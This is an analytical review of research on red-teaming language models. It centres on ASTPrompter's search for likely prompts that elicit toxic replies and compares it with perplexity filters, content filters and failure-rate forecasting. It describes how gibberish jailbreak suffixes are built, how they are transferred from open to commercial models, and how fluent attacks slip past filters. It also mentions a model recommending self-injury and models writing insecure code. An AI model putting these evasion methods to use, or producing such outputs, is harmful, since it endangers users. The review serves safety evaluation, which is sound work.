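Hardy and colleagues also tried using the attacks to improve the safety of GPT-2, which has no safety training. They generated continuations of the Reddit texts with both a trained attacker and an untuned model, then trained GPT-2 with DPO to prefer the untuned model's continuations. This teaches GPT-2 not to write like the attacker, which makes sense if the attacks are text that a model might produce by itself.

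To test the hardened model, they used a TinyLlama attacker and started the conversations from two sets of prompts meant to elicit harm, RealToxicityPrompts and BAD, instead of harmless Reddit texts:

| Starting prompts | Defender score before | Defender score after | Combined score before | Combined score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.239 | 0.204 |
| BAD | 0.160 | 0.076 | 0.494 | 0.436 |

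(The preprint's table does not label the second row as BAD, but the accompanying description makes this the natural reading.)

The defender scores fell by 44 and 52 per cent, so GPT-2's own replies became much less harmful. The combined scores fell by only 15 and 12 per cent, as expected, since they also include the attacker's text and the attacker had not changed. The defender score is the fairer measure of whether the training worked.

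The experiment doesn't show that likely attacks make better training examples than unlikely ones, although Hardy and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for seeking likely attacks. To show it, they would have needed to train a second GPT-2 in the same way on high-perplexity attacks, which the attacker without the perplexity term could have supplied. Training on ordinary toxic web text would also have been a useful comparison, since any examples of what not to write might have lowered the scores.

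Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to refuse a different kind of attack, generated by AdvPrompter. The models became more robust, while their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed high. Hardy and colleagues report only harm scores for the hardened GPT-2. These scores can also fall because a model has become bland or incoherent, so a measure of how well it still predicts ordinary text would have made the improvement easier to interpret.

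## Whether likely failures matter more than gibberish attacks

In the May 2025 preprint, Hardy and colleagues build their case for likely triggers from three premises and a conclusion:

1. Text that the defender finds probable is more likely to come up in ordinary use.
2. Such text is harder to filter out.
3. It makes better negative examples when developers train a model to be safer.
4. Red teaming should therefore search for probable triggers explicitly, instead of accepting any trigger that works.

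### Who writes the prompts

The failure rate in ordinary use is

$$
P(\text{failure})=\sum_x p_{\text{user}}(x)\,p_{\text{fail}}(x),
$$

where *p*_user(*x*) is the probability that someone enters prompt *x*, and *p*_fail(*x*) is the probability that the model then produces something harmful. ASTPrompter uses the defender's probabilities in place of *p*_user. That works only if people write roughly what the model would write, and the preprint's own figures suggest that they don't. Llama found the human-written BAD prompts 1.8 times less probable per token than ASTPrompter's text, or about 190,000 times less probable over 20 tokens.

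The comparison is a little unfair to the premise because the crowdworkers weren't replying to Llama, which raises the perplexity of their remarks. A better test would use the Reddit corpus that supplied the seeds, since it also contains people's real replies. If those replies had much lower perplexity than ASTPrompter's text, the premise would look much stronger.

Text that nobody would type can also have low perplexity. In one GPT-2 test in the January 2025 preprint, the lowest log perplexity was 0.009, so GPT-2 gave each token a probability of about 99 per cent on average. A passage like that is probably one repeated phrase. Averaging per token also ignores length, which makes perplexity an even weaker guide to real use.

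Hardy and colleagues also did not test any instruction-tuned chat models, which are nearly all the public uses. Developers train these models mainly to write the assistant's side of a conversation, so the probability they assign to a user's message may be a poor guide to what users send.

The best reply is to consider only cases without users. A model that writes a long story, or an agent that rereads its own notes, is continuing its own text, so the defender's probabilities are exactly the right ones. But in these cases it is simpler to let the model run and count the failures. The untuned baseline does this, so its 2.6 per cent directly estimates the failure rate for those seeds and sampling settings, unlike ASTPrompter's 39 per cent. Failures at that rate are common enough to find by sampling, whereas a trained attacker is most useful when failures are too rare to appear in a sample of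 practical size.

Two later projects that build on adaptive stress testing or on ASTPrompter do not use the defender's probabilities. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on ASTPrompter, looked for ordinary coding requests that lead models to write insecure code. Their search targets the product in the formula above, *p*_user times *p*_fail. A language model rewrites a request, and the search moves to the new version with a probability that depends on how the two products compare. But the team had no estimate of *p*_user, so they assumed that all fluent requests are equally likely. *p*_user then cancels out of the comparison, and only the failure rate guides the search. The requests stay realistic because a language model writes them and a filter removes any mention of attacks or vulnerabilities.

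On 250 such requests, the models wrote vulnerable code 23 per cent of the time on average, even when told to write secure code and given a description of the weaknesses to avoid. Harmless-looking requests drew vulnerable code more often than scenarios written directly from descriptions of known weaknesses. Einstein and colleagues suggest that safety training has made malicious requests less successful but has done little to reduce accidental harm, which would be a good reason to test ordinary inputs.

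The requests behind the 23 per cent were developed from a catalogue of common weaknesses, so it is not the rate for everyday programming. *SecureForge* has better evidence of that rate from 203 real tasks in recorded sessions with coding agents. A program that checks code without running it found that 22 of them (11 per cent) introduced at least one new weakness. Some of these weaknesses may be impossible to exploit, but the requests came from real users, so nobody had to guess at *p*_user.

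Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues brought adaptive stress testing back to driving in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*. Language models drove a simulated car using a prompt that described the traffic, and a tree search altered the prompt. The search could hide the position, speed, acceleration or lane data, add noise, shuffle the details, remove worked examples, or set a cautious or aggressive driving style, which gives 240 possible prompt settings. The researchers consider a prompt realistic if a faulty sensor or a change of wording could produce it.

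The search looked for settings in which the model crashed or gave inconsistent answers. When it covered the whole space, Llama 3.2 3B chose at least three different actions in five attempts in about 60 per cent of the settings, and Qwen 3.0 8B did so in 24 per cent. The reward has no likelihood term, so losing one sensor counts the same as losing another, however often each one fails. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could add a penalty for unlikely sensor failures. That penalty would be easier to justify than ASTPrompter's, because engineers can measure how often a sensor fails.

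### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested one on attacks that add 20 tokens of optimized gibberish to a harmful request. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the same kind of requests without the gibberish, so all the plainly worded harmful requests passed. At most 1 per cent of the attacks got past the filter on any of five chat models.

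Hardy and colleagues are therefore right that probable text passes this kind of filter. The filter also flagged about 6 per cent of ordinary instructions, and about 9 per cent when it checked them in ten-token windows. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many harmless queries to drop, and suggested using the filter to select prompts for further checks. Researchers still use it as a standard test. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) includes it among the defences used to evaluate a new attack.

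Jain and colleagues also added a perplexity term to the program that builds the gibberish. When the term had enough weight, nearly all the attacks passed the simple filter, but 20-token attacks then worked about as well as making the request directly. The program swaps individual tokens and has difficulty finding a string that is both fluent and effective. Attackers such as ASTPrompter avoid much of this difficulty because they start from a language model that already writes fluently.

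ASTPrompter has an advantage over gibberish attacks in getting past filters, but it is less clear that it gets past filters that stop other fluent attacks. Hardy and colleagues didn't run a filter, but their figures suggest what one would do. The highest log perplexity of any prompt was 7.6 for ASTPrompter and 7.8 for AdvPrompter, while the untuned model's own text went up to 14.1. A threshold high enough to pass all of the untuned model's text would pass every prompt from both attackers. A much lower threshold would catch some AdvPrompter text, but it would also catch a lot of human writing, since the two have similar average perplexity.

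A content filter is a bigger problem for the premise. Llama Guard was the judge in the May tests, so a developer who ran it on the model's output with the same settings would block every success that Hardy and colleagues report.

The reply is that an output filter doesn't change the model, and people who download an open model can run it without the filter. Screening the input instead would miss attacks that open with an innocent remark about politics. Testers could also use one classifier as a filter and reward the attacker only for harm that a second classifier finds in the output that gets through. This small change would show whether probable prompts get past a realistic defence.

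### Likely text as training data

Hardy and colleagues rely on Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, for the claim that low-perplexity attacks make better negative examples. They misread that work as showing that models learn more effectively from low-perplexity data, and infer that the most useful negative examples will also have low perplexity.

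Thrush and colleagues measured how well each of 90 public language models predicted text from 9,841 web domains. For each domain, they checked whether the models that predicted its text better also did better on a benchmark. They then trained new models on the domains where this relationship was strongest. This selection depends on how the models differ on a domain, not on the domain's average perplexity.

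Suppose three models score 70, 60 and 50 on a benchmark. Their log perplexities are 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0 on domain A, and 2.2, 2.0 and 2.1 on domain B. The method selects A because the models with higher benchmark scores have lower perplexity on it, even though all three assign A a much lower probability than B. The method uses only the models' ranks within each domain, so adding 1 to every log perplexity for A would not change the selection.

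In the initial experiments, with models of 160 million parameters, the method roughly matched the best existing filter, which depended on hand-picked examples of good text. But those experiments tested skills such as answering science questions and predicting the last word of a passage, not safety, and the method selected text for models to imitate. The results therefore don't show which examples work best for teaching a model what to avoid.

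Hardy and colleagues also cite Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, for the importance of safety work before a model becomes a chatbot. That citation holds up. Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data, gave them the usual safety tuning, and then trained them further on school maths problems. The maths training nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the ordinary model, although it contained nothing harmful. These are the rates after that last step:

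| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rephrased harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Labelling harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining brought the rate down to about 8 per cent. Removing harmful material made the model slightly easier to attack, while presenting it in a context that explained the harm made the model safer. These results support training on harmful examples, but Maini and colleagues chose the examples by harm score, not perplexity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that adding synthetic text during pretraining improves alignment and complements later training, but neither result supports favouring probable text over improbable text.

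A better argument for the premise is that training against a negative example makes the model less likely to write it, which prevents more failures when the model was likely to write it in the first place. If a model writes a certain kind of hostile passage once in a thousand conversations, halving that rate prevents real failures, whereas halving the probability of a string it would never write prevents none unless the training also affects other text. This is a reason to choose negative examples close to what the model already writes, as in the GPT-2 hardening test.

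*SecureForge* gives some indirect support. Einstein and colleagues used the failures they found to rewrite the models' standing instructions, which cut the rate of vulnerable code by up to 48 per cent on new requests. The improvement carried over to the real coding tasks, even though they had used none of those tasks in the optimization. Examples that look like ordinary use can therefore lead to fixes that help in ordinary use. Like the GPT-2 test, though, this experiment lacked a comparison with improbable examples.

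### Probability and severity

Even if all three premises were true, the most probable failures might not matter most. A natural way to compare failures is by expected harm, which is a failure's probability times its severity.

Suppose an assistant holds 100 million conversations. It insults a user in one of every 10,000 conversations, and each insult does one unit of harm. In one of every 10 million, it recommends a fatal dose of a drug, which does 100,000 units of harm. The 10,000 insults do 10,000 units of harm in total, while the ten fatal recommendations do a million. The fatal advice is 1,000 times rarer than the insults but does 100 times as much harm. The insults would do more harm in total only if each fatal recommendation were less than 1,000 times as harmful as an insult.

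ASTPrompter's reward can't compare the severity of failures. An insult and an answer that gives a fatal dose could both score 0.99 with Llama Guard, and the reward would then favour whichever had the more probable prompt. This is reasonable when failures are similarly severe, such as different routes to the same kind of abuse. If they range from mild to grave, testers would need to score severity separately or run a separate search for each kind of harm.

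Deliberate attackers can make an improbable prompt common. Suppose a string of gibberish reliably makes the assistant recommend the fatal dose. Nobody would type it by accident, and the defender would assign it almost no probability. But if someone posts it online and 500 people paste it in, it causes 500 failures, compared with ten accidental ones. How often the string appears then depends on how many people want the result and can find the string. Jain and colleagues note that attackers can build such strings on open models and then use them on commercial ones.

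Likely triggers matter most for failures that hurt people who weren't trying to cause them, such as a hostile reply to an innocent question, while gibberish matters most when someone wants the harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon. Hardy and colleagues accept part of this. They grant that searches which ignore perplexity may be useful for finding worst-case attacks on models after safety training, and their case for likely triggers is mainly about base models.

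### From one failure to a failure rate

Finding the most likely failure also doesn't show how often a system fails. The most likely failure might have a probability of one in a million, but if there are 100,000 others at one in 10 million each, the system fails about once in 100 runs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate rates more directly. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. If a model answers *n* queries once each, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

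$$
1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),
$$

where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i*. With 10,000 queries at one in 10,000 each, this comes to 63 per cent, although every individual query looks safe. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where the overall risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to elicit a given behaviour. They use the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and assume that −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000. When they used 900 queries to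 forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure, which is fairly accurate for behaviour this rare.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, so they also depend on knowing what users will ask. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past usage or a small trial release, though they generated their own with a language model. They also point out that an optimized search can find failures too rare to ever occur and miss others by searching in the wrong place. ASTPrompter's perplexity term is meant to address the overly rare failures, but it doesn't help find the missed ones.

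Other researchers both search for realistic triggers and estimate how often the behaviour follows. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, uses reinforcement learning to train language models to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour, according to its entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann describes a model that recommended self-injury in response to a prompt from a simulated user in distress.

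Such replies are so rare that the prompt writer would almost never earn a reward. ASTPrompter's combined score addresses the same difficulty. Transluce addresses it by sampling replies from a second model and using them to calculate a lower bound on how strongly the target tends towards the behaviour. The bound gives a useful signal even when the target hasn't yet produced the behaviour. However, it applies to the prompts under test and doesn't measure how many people would send them.

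The same limit applies to Bloom, an evaluation tool from Anthropic, which generates its own scenarios and reports the share of runs in which a behaviour scores above a threshold. That share can help compare models, but it would match the rate in real use only if the scenarios matched those in real use.

*BLOOM-WILT* measures the likelihood of the target's replies instead of the prompts. It steers the target towards replies that show the behaviour over others that would be equally probable without steering. It found more misbehaviour than a baseline auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, without making the replies less probable than the baseline's. The target's own probabilities are a sound measure here because the target writes the replies. The prompts still come from another language model, so *p*_user remains unknown.
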